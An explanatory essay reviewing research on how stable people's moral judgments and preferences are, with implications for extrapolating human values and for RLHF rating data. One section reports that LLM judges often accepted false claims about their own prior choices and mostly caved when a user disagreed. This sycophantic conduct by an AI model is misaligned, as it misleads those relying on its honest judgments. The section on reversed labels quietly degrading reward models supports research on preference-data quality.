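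Everyone then moved a slider to show how far they agreed that in life-or-death situations you should always do whatever it takes to save the most lives. The slider had no numbers, which made it hard to remember an answer, and people also rated five other statements, which helped hide the study's purpose. Nobody mentioned a conflict. About six hours later, 67 people came back, judged some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

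People who had read the transplant story agreed with the principle less, by d = 0.79 at first and 0.59 six hours later. A second experiment, with 117 people who completed both parts, added participants who rated the principle only after the delay. The results are easier to compare when expressed as the chance that a random person from the control group agreed with the principle more than a random person who had read the story, which would be 50% if the story had no effect. The first experiment's figures are converted from d.

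| | Right after the stories | Six hours later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71% | 66% |
| Second experiment, rated twice | 82% | 80% |
| Second experiment, rated only later | | 67% |

The last row is the most informative, because those people had no earlier rating to repeat. One story, with no explanation attached, still seemed to affect them that evening. But nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so Horne and colleagues inferred the change from a difference between groups. About two thirds of the participants never came back, although those who did had started with ratings similar to those of the people who didn't. Six hours is also a short time over which to test whether a change in moral belief lasts.

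People may not have changed their values. Someone can agree with doing "whatever it takes" without thinking of cutting up a patient. Horne and colleagues consider this reading but think people probably did have killing in mind, since the principle is about life and death. If they didn't, they only learned from the story what they had been agreeing to. That sort of change would be desirable in CEV.

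### Which side people give up

Horne and colleagues' participants gave their verdict on the transplant before they considered the principle, and couldn't go back to change it. In *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, Schönegger and Grodeck (2022) let people change either one. Their online experiment with 600 participants concerned population ethics, which includes questions such as how many people there should be and how well off. Someone might endorse the principle that more total happiness is always better but recoil from an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. When participants' principles and verdicts conflicted, they could drop the principle, change the verdict, or leave the conflict unresolved. They gave up principles more readily than verdicts, a result reflected in the title of a later version, *Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022).

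This is the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result with gambles, where people mostly kept the rule and changed the choice. One possible reason is that people don't care much which of two small gambles they get but do care about killing a patient. Moral principles in these experiments also tend to contain the word "always", so a single exception refutes them. In both kinds of experiment, people may be giving up whichever attitude they hold less strongly. That would also explain why the verdict on Switch moved toward the verdict on Push, but hardly the other way round.

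People treat rules about facts in a similar way. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, studied factual beliefs, not values. Suppose you believe that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, but then learn that this person is concentrating well. The researchers asked 62 people to explain conflicts of this kind. In 83% of the explanations the researchers could classify, people changed the general rule, often by adding an exception, such as one for people who cope well with worry. In the other 17%, they rejected the particular fact.

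In a second experiment, 60 people received an explanation and said how they would revise their beliefs. Of the revisions that could be classified, 86% changed the rule or made some other broad change. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the explanations were all exceptions to the rule, and the researchers told people that the source was trustworthy.

The exceptions suggest that some people who seemed to abandon a principle in the moral experiments may have only amended it. After the transplant story, a sensible person might want to say "save the most lives, but don't kill anyone to do it". A slider can record this only as weaker agreement, and a choice between keeping and dropping the principle can't record it at all.

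The order of presentation might determine whether people revise their principle or their judgment about a case, but the evidence is patchy. Horne and colleagues always presented the case before the principle, so their study doesn't show whether people who had just committed themselves to saving the most lives would have defended that principle. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), 62% of philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first endorsed double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the other cases first. The 2015 experiment did not replicate this difference, with figures of 59% and 62%.

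But it did find that the choice of cases could affect whether people endorsed a principle. Among the academics who weren't philosophers, 60% endorsed double effect if they had seen Push and 50% if they had seen Drop. The doctrine treats the two cases identically, since both use a person's death as a means. Seeing someone pushed by hand apparently made people look for a principle that would condemn it, and double effect was one they were offered.

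### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the result of working back and forth between principles and cases, adjusting each until they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, anyone using this method must decide which judgments to start from. A permissive version admits any opinion, while stricter versions admit only considered judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to reflect were a mild version of the stricter rule, and they did not reduce the order effects.

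For CEV, it matters whether people who start with different views end up with the same ones. Carlsmith argued that even one person might end up with different views if they heard the same arguments in a different order. A 2013 forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, raises the possibility that the person might never settle on a view, and might drift from one position to another each time they revisit an argument they have already heard.

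Computer simulations support the idea that there can be several end points. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that a formal model of reflective equilibrium didn't produce a unique result but did increase agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, guaranteed that each simulated agent would reach an equilibrium, but still found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on just a few. These results are compatible, since views can move closer together without meeting. Partial agreement is useful to an AI that acts only where wishes agree. But real people may do worse than simulated agents, because they can get bored, misread the question or cling to their first answer.

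Recent experiments have tested smaller steps. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments in which some participants thought about their reasons and others relied on intuition. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. It also made them more inclined to act in one experiment and less inclined in another, but did neither in the third.

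In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas. They judged them again after a control task or a short summary of how controversial the dilemma was, how certain the group was, or both. A judgment counted as weaker if the person changed their verdict or lost confidence in it. In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, compared with 15.9% after the summary of controversy. But all three summaries also made other judgments stronger. So telling people that others disagree about a question can change their judgments, and not always in the same direction.

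To test convergence directly, researchers could randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same cases in opposite orders, show everyone the conflicts among their own judgments, and let them revise both those judgments and their principles. If the groups still differed at the end, the views treated as people's real ones would depend partly on the order of the cases.

### What framing effects prove

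The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know it, those intuitions need support from other beliefs.
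2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and people ought to know this.
4. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

The second premise rests on the idea that if someone calls an act wrong under one description and acceptable under an equivalent one, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken. Hermann (2017), who criticizes the argument, describes its conclusion as a need to confirm every moral belief.

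Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong. She argues that a small framing effect doesn't make a belief unreliable, and that reliability depends on how likely the frame is to determine the verdict. In one of her examples, a man lies about a defect to sell his car. When people read first about him lying to a stranger and then about him lying to a friend, 88% said that lying to the friend was worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. She estimates from this 22-point difference that 78% of people would have given the same answer either way. Her average across many such comparisons is 80%, which leaves 20% whose answer depends on the frame. That is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested was too much.

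McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers. In the car example, 22% of people would have changed if everyone who changed did so in the same direction. But another 12% could have changed in each direction and canceled each other out, for a total of 46%. The stable share could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 78%, and Demaree-Cotton's figure is the top of that range. Similarly, in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment with gambles, the totals barely changed even though 65 people switched sides.

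Giving the same people both versions of a moral question tests whether framing changes their individual judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgments.

Demaree-Cotton could reply that people whose answers depend on the frame are still right under one of the two frames. If 20% of people would change their answer and both frames are equally common, framing makes only about 10% of answers wrong. She also expects strong everyday convictions to be steadier than judgments about strange dilemmas, which seems likely. But real life may frame a question in several ways at once, and she concedes that nobody had tested how such effects combine.

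She leaves the disease problem out of her average because participants say what they would choose, not what is morally right. By her own method, at most 53% of the philosophers' answers to it would be stable. Leaving it out makes sense if the question is whether moral beliefs are justified. But an AI following CEV has to choose between programs, so it can't ignore the problem for that reason.

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument depends on one of the two verdicts being false, but CEV asks what a person would want, and a constructed preference needn't be an error. However, whoever words the question then has some control over the preference. How much control is acceptable depends on the consequences of the answer. McDonald and colleagues make a similar point about moral judgments, arguing that a degree of unreliability that is harmless in a survey may be unacceptable if a mistake would break up a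 family.

Framing can affect people even when their verdicts don't change. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing also alters how strongly people hold their intuitions, and that this is a problem by itself. It would be a problem for Armstrong's method, which weights preferences by strength and adds them up, because two wordings could produce different totals even if every verdict stayed the same.

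Some moral questions may be less sensitive to framing than others. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh) discusses a study in which framing didn't affect people's judgments about which features of a case matter morally, and reports that clearer wording made people agree more. An AI might therefore get steadier answers by asking whether it matters that a death is a means rather than a side effect than by asking for another verdict on the boxcar. It would still have to find out how much each feature matters, and framing could affect that answer too.

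## Studies that ask the same moral questions again

Researchers can use a long series of choices to estimate how much each feature of a moral case matters to people, instead of asking them directly. Several studies have done this with the question of who should get a donated kidney, presenting some cases repeatedly to see whether people give the same answer. The researchers did not explain inconsistencies or reword the questions, so the results show how much moral choices vary when nobody is trying to change them. Anyone who thinks an explanation changed people's minds has to compare the change with this variation.

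### Ten sessions of kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small online studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, people saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which of the two should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 19 of 30 people in the first study and the 52 of 82 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

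Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which almost everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% for three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues report 10% to 18% instability on controversial cases, although the averages they list for the pairs that actually divided people range only from about 10% to 14%.

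After each choice in the second study, a window asked people to confirm it or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so the check caught little of the instability. Careless clicks probably weren't the main cause of the inconsistent answers, since people could correct them. An AI that asks "are you sure?" straight after an answer may learn that the person meant it, but not whether they would give the same answer later.

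Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On the controversial pairs, people took longer on average when they went against their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds) than when they stuck to it (9 to 10 seconds).

### Scoring a coin toss

Response stability can't fall below 50%, so it is tempting to read 50% as the score of someone answering at random. But the score always counts whichever answer came up more often, and ten coin tosses usually don't split five and five. For an even number of tosses, the average score is

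½ + ½ × (chance of an exact tie).

Ten coin tosses split evenly only about 25% of the time, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 62% on average. With six tosses the average is 66%, and with twenty it is 59%. A score of 65% can therefore be close to what chance would produce, and people who answer fewer times can look more consistent by chance.

The score also ignores the order of the answers. Here are two invented people who see the same pair of patients twice in each of five sessions:

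| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 60% |
| Ben | A, B | B, A | A, B | A, A | B, A | 60% |

Ana seems to have changed her mind after the third session, while Ben's answers look no better than guesses. Both score slightly below what coin flips would score on average.

### A larger study

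Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. These are two of them:

| | Easier pair: A | Easier pair: B | Harder pair: A | Harder pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
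| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the easier pair, patient A's only advantage is five extra years of life, while in the harder pair each patient has four advantages. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was lowest for the two pairs where most features favored the same patient.

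To measure how difficult a pair was for a particular person, the researchers used that person's answers to other pairs to estimate a weight w for each feature. The model assumes that

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = Σ w × (A's value − B's value),

where the sum runs over all eight features. If the sum is 0, the patients are tied and the person is equally likely to choose either. If it is 2, they choose A about 88% of the time. People's answers were less stable when the sum was closer to 0. They were also less stable among people who took more features into account.

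Part of this link could be automatic, because someone who answers erratically gets small weights in such a model, which makes every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that people gave steadier answers when one patient scored well above the other.

The model also implies that a person can waver without changing their values. If the sum is always 1, they will choose A 73% of the time and B the other 27%. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be close to indifferent, which could be a stable attitude. If the choice were between pizza toppings, an AI could then serve either one, but patients who need a kidney do care who gets it, and a near tie in somebody's mind is a poor reason to let that person's mood that day decide.

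### Do people's priorities change?

Keswani and colleagues' second measure, model stability, is meant to detect changes in how people decide. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then had two sessions' models choose between the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. The score is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

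The score corrects for chance, so two models that agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance score 0.6. The models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but constant noise shouldn't produce any decline, since sessions a week apart would be as similar as sessions two days apart. Some people's priorities probably drifted, or their answers deteriorated as the study went on.

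A low score for one person doesn't prove that their priorities changed, because 60 answers are not many to fit a model to. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with an artificial chooser that always followed the same rule, favoring whoever had waited longer, then whoever had more dependents, and so on. Models fitted to the artificial chooser's answers from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real people.

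Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person from different sessions. Boerstler and colleagues find this surprising, but the comparison isn't fair. They fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, and the models of the same person to one session each. Models fitted to less data would agree less even if nobody's preferences had changed.

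### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both measures, which gives four groups:

| | Model stable | Model unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Response stable** | 147 people, who used few features and relied more and more on the most important one | 49 people, who did the same but started with a more complicated way of deciding |
| **Response unstable** | 55 people, who used many features in much the same way throughout | 153 people, who used the most features and kept changing how much each one mattered |

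A split at the median makes about half of the participants "unstable" however steady they are, so these groups are not natural types. The formula for overall model stability also adds up the scores for consecutive sessions, so people who completed fewer sessions would look less stable unless the researchers adjusted for this. Only 132 people completed all five sessions.

People who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the two groups with steady answers, the ratings matched the models less well, apparently because people said they cared about more features than they used. The result is borderline, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. If it holds up, some people get steadier answers by ignoring things they think are important, and an AI that trusted those answers most would ignore the same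 things.

### Predicting people who waver

Keswani and colleagues trained AI models to predict answers the models hadn't seen. When they trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they trained a single model on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 percentage points.

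But the pooled model made more errors than the individual models in every group, so the gap can only have narrowed because predictions got much worse for steady people. The two gaps imply that the pooled model's error rate for them was at least 11 points higher than the individual models'. An AI that relies on other people's choices would therefore lose the most accuracy when predicting people who have given it clear answers of their own.

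Predictions for the unstable group got worse over time, which is better evidence that their values were changing than their high error rate. The researchers trained models on each of the first four sessions and tested them on later ones. Errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, and the result narrowly missed significance in the other. Constant noise in people's answers would make predictions bad from the start but no worse later. If someone gives their usual answer to a case 80% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers to it without information about what makes them waver, so a high error rate alone doesn't show that their values are changing.

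### Sacrificial dilemmas, a week later

In the kidney studies, people choose between two patients, whereas in sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, they decide whether to act at all. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about killing one person to save five, then the same six again six to eight days later. People answered on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not).

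Between 8% and 20% of people changed sides on each dilemma, averaging 14%. The transplant case, which nearly everybody condemns, had the fewest changes. Those who changed sides moved by an average of 3.6 points, which is more than a small shift around the middle of the scale. But 46% of people never changed sides on any of the six dilemmas.

Test-retest reliability is how consistently people answer the same question when asked again later. Psychologists usually report it as a correlation and often treat 0.70 as good enough. The average here was 0.66. Earlier studies of moral questionnaires had found values from 0.44 to 0.82. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that judgments about dilemmas, such as trolley problems, were about as stable as answers to two such questionnaires.

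The 14% isn't directly comparable with Boerstler and colleagues' almost identical figures for controversial kidney cases, because the two studies count different things. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time, since 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24. Allowing for differences in how steady people are lowers the figure for the controversial kidney cases to about 20%. By the same measure, those cases produced somewhat more switching than the dilemmas did.

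Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons. They expected changes made for reasons to last, so they brought 241 people back for a third week. People who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first two weeks had about five times the odds of changing sides again, and the researchers concluded that the changes generally hadn't lasted.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Those odds and the overall rate of switching suggest that roughly a third of the people who changed sides changed back. If the answers had been pure noise, nearly half should have changed back, because when someone's first two answers differ, a random third answer is equally likely to match either one. Noise could therefore explain much of the switching, but many of the changes may have lasted at least a week.

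The participants' own accounts also suggest that reasons played a limited part in these changes. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people made only about 19% of the switches. Tests of reflective and open-minded thinking hardly predicted who would switch. However, people are often wrong about why they changed an answer, and one of those tests was unreliable in this sample.

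### Noise, fatigue or a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues ask what an AI should do when somebody's moral choices change. It could follow the earlier choices, the later ones, some combination, or none of them. They argue that the right option depends on why the choices changed, and that it can't be determined from the choices alone.

The people who relied more and more on a single feature may have been getting tired, since each session took about 22 minutes and consisted of 60 similar decisions. Looking only at the number of dependents is an easy way to get through the last twenty. Or they may have started out unsure, practiced on a few hundred patients, and worked out that they cared most about dependents. The AI should give more weight to their early choices if they were tired and to their late ones if they were learning, but both explanations can produce exactly the same choices.

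The people who kept using many features are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a preference yet, and then the AI should show them more cases and wait. Or they may think that a decision about somebody's life should involve weighing everything afresh each time. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI could then accept their current preferences but show them where they had answered the same case differently. That would be a reconciliation step like the one in the experiments on gambles.

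Better-designed studies could separate some of these explanations. If fatigue is the cause, people should go back to using more features after a long break. Ben's switching within sessions looks like noise. Ana switched once, in session four, and never switched back, which looks like a change of mind, though she may just have adopted a shortcut. Asking her why she switched would help. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against their judgments between sessions. If only a randomly chosen half received the arguments, the other half would show how many people change their answers anyway. Humphrey and Kruse's experiment on the Allais problem lacked this comparison.

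*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also reports unstable answers in ratings used to train AI, and offers a simpler way of sorting them. If a person answers the same question differently at different times, they probably have a "non-attitude", meaning they answered without having an opinion. If rewording the question changes the answer, they probably constructed the preference on the spot. Under this scheme, non-attitudes should count for little or nothing. This would be sensible for Ben, but it would also discard Ana's answers, even if she had thought hard about the patients and reached a better view.

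Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question also can't identify people who consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. One participant might take "who should receive the kidney" to mean who would benefit most medically, and another might take it to mean who deserves it. Both could have perfect response stability, and an AI that treated their disagreement as a conflict of values would be partly mistaken.

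### Who took part, and for how long

Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people and analyzed 404, and only 132 completed all five sessions. People who stay for hours of questions are probably more patient than those who leave, and may be more consistent too. Both kidney studies also discarded unusually slow answers. Slow answers tended to be less stable, so discarding them probably made people's answers look more stable than they were.

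None of the participants had any stake in the outcome. Doctors who allocate real organs might give steadier answers because they have thought about the question for years, or they might find it harder because they have met the patients.

The longest of these studies lasted about two weeks, while CEV may involve predicting what someone would want after years of thought. Moral attitudes can be fairly stable over somewhat longer periods. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) reports five studies of attitudes toward 19 topics, with gaps of two days to two months. Attitudes were more stable when people saw them as a moral matter. In one study, 454 students rated alcohol twice, about two months apart. A one-point difference in the first rating predicted a difference of 0.83 points in the second among students who saw their attitude as more of a moral matter,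 and 0.67 points among those who saw it as less of one.

But an attitude toward alcohol is a general view, while in the hard kidney cases several general views conflict. Someone might believe for decades that parents of young children should get priority and that nobody should have to wait nine years for a transplant. They could still waver between a patient with two children who has waited nine years and a patient with four who has waited seven.

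## Swapped answers and the ratings used to train AI

Language models learn what people like from human ratings. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred reply higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores without drifting too far from where it started.

This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, treats each rating as a sign of what the rater prefers. That assumption would be safer if people recognized their own answers and stood by them. Psychologists have tested whether they do by secretly swapping people's answers.

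### A survey that changed its own questions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and revealed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

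Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness. People caught only 47% of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned afterwards. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had just said. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice, but about 31% of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

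Hall and colleagues considered using this to test whether an attitude is real, but were reluctant because the test would imply that about half of Swedes have no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues in the news. They also suggested that some flexibility about difficult issues may be good.

### Whether the new answer sticks

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people in Sweden to rate political statements on a tablet. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. People could correct any answer that looked wrong, and corrected about half of the swaps. They rated the same statements again a few minutes and about a week later. The table shows how many answers had crossed from agreement to disagreement, or the reverse. The last row combines the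 two rows above it, weighted by how often people accepted a swap.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not swapped | 11% | 12% |
| Swapped and corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Swapped and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| All swapped answers | 43% | 26% |

The 41% overstates the effect. People had been less confident about the answers whose swaps they accepted, so more of those answers might have changed sides anyway. Because the tablet swapped answers at random, the fair comparison is between all the swapped answers and all the unswapped ones. By that comparison, the swap still accounted for about 14 percentage points a week later, a large effect given that people were offered no argument.

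Half of the participants had to explain their answers. Among people who accepted a swap, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further on the 100-point scale. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. But people who had to give reasons caught more swaps, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to move. Across all the swapped answers in the first experiment, explaining added only about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

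Other studies give mixed results. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that swapping people's choices between faces changed their preferences, but Strandberg and colleagues note that this effect was gone after a week. During a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers to place the respondents in the opposite political camp, and the respondents noticed at most 22% of the changes. Their voting intentions shifted afterwards, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no such shift in Argentina. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

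An AI that interviews people about their wishes could change what they think they want through an honest mistake. If it wrongly tells the pizza eater that they said texture mattered most, and asks them why, they may give a good reason and come to believe that texture did matter most.

### Swapping a rater's choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested swapped answers on the kind of task used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and explained half of their choices. For four of the choices they explained, the page asking for an explanation presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. The reply they had chosen was no longer on the screen.

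People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a reply about the planet Venus, then saw a different one that called Lucifer a planet, and praised the second reply as specific and accurate.

The 91% depends on a strict definition of noticing. Two AI raters read the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that the reply wasn't the one they had picked, so criticizing the reply wasn't enough. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

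The figure also doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong. An ordinary rating site records the first click and doesn't swap the replies, so a person who would accept the wrong reply if it were swapped in a few seconds later may still have clicked on the one they preferred.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu also deliberately reversed some labels and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores a small reward model gave to preferred and rejected replies. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. But reversing 10% lowered the standard measure of accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a company could easily miss the damage. The experiment doesn't show how many labels in real datasets are wrong.

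### Why people say nothing

Weak preferences probably explain part of the failure to object. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would have given 50%, so many of the pairs may have been close to a tie. People who hardly care which reply wins have little reason to remember their choice or complain. Inattention could also be a factor in an online task, but it is a less convincing explanation for the earlier studies, where people read the swapped answers aloud.

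Forgetting can't fully explain why people miss swaps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people who had missed a swapped rating could reproduce their original rating as well as people who had caught the swap. Some of Wu's participants also gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen, even though they were being shown the other one.

People may also notice a swap without reporting it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 64 people choosing between photographs or faces, since pupils widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to report it, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key. That seems plausible, but a wider pupil shows only that the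 person registered something, perhaps without knowing what was wrong.

So a failure to object doesn't prove that somebody had no preference. A diner who gets the wrong pizza and tells the waiter it's lovely may still have wanted the one they ordered. But these experiments do show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that an answer is the person's own. A quick confirmation, such as the one in the kidney study, is poor evidence too.

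### Fifteen AI judges

Companies can also use language models as raters. Wu gave 200 pairs of replies to each of fifteen models, which chose the better reply and explained why. Wu then told each model, in a calm follow-up message, that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

This was an easier test than the human one, because the model's own choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state their choice without giving reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to fool. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 52%. Six models rejected nearly all the false statements with or without reasons.

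Open disagreement worked much better than misinformation. In another condition, the message correctly stated what the model had chosen, but said the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model gave in 91% of the time, among the thirteen models left after a coding error spoiled the test for two. The models tested were mostly older or smaller ones by late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. But the results suggest two separate weaknesses, since a model can remember what it chose and still abandon it when somebody disagrees.

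### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues, whose position paper proposed sorting answers by how they change, have since revised it under the title *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They distinguish four kinds of rating. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100:

| Kind of rating | Diagnostic sign | Example | What to do with it |
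|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine preference | Stays much the same when the question is repeated, reworded or reordered | None in these cases, which were all unstable. The nearest was a political reply rated 63 and 85 | Keep it, or allow more thought if it is still unsettled |
| Constructed preference | Changes with the wording | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
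| Non-attitude, an answer given without any opinion | Changes when the same question comes back | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 by one person | Leave it out |
| Measurement artifact | Makes no sense for the reply, or depends on the order of the options | A reply that merely repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task |

The distinctions are useful, but the researchers didn't really use these diagnostics to sort the PRISM ratings. They started with 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. By the rule in the table, all 44 should be non-attitudes. Instead, the researchers judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that sort of content, which they acknowledge took interpretation. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled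 preference. Because they sorted the cases by content, their finding that greetings produce non-attitudes and political questions produce constructed preferences is close to circular.

The dataset *PluriHarms* (2026) contains Americans' ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, so comparing their ratings tests the effect of wording. A person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0.

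The wording may not have caused all of this. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were 48 and 49. If one wording sounded more alarming, the averages should have differed more. People's ratings may simply have varied from one answer to the next, and nobody rated the same wording twice to show by how much. The reactor pair is better evidence of a framing effect, because its average fell from 80 to 65.

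### The same replies in two formats

The format of the question matters too. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge 720 pairs of replies twice. In one format they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they saw both replies and picked the better one, or neither.

A student's scores for two replies and direct choice between them agreed on which was better, or on a tie, only 60% of the time. Two different students choosing between the same replies agreed 59% of the time. After a correction for chance, students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other (0.50 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most mismatches were between a preference in one format and a tie in the other. Students reversed their preference in about 12% of all comparisons.

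Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may be measuring different things. That would fit the gamblers whose prices disagreed with their choices. However, the students never repeated the same format, so some of the mismatch could be normal variation in how people answer from one time to the next.

Only about a quarter of the cases on which raters differed sharply in one format were also contentious in the other. A researcher who discarded "ambiguous" cases would therefore remove mostly different ones depending on which format they had used.

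### Removing the inconsistent raters

One reason to drop people whose answers are inconsistent is that random answers carry no information about anyone's values. Another is that when a question has only a few raters, one careless person can decide the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

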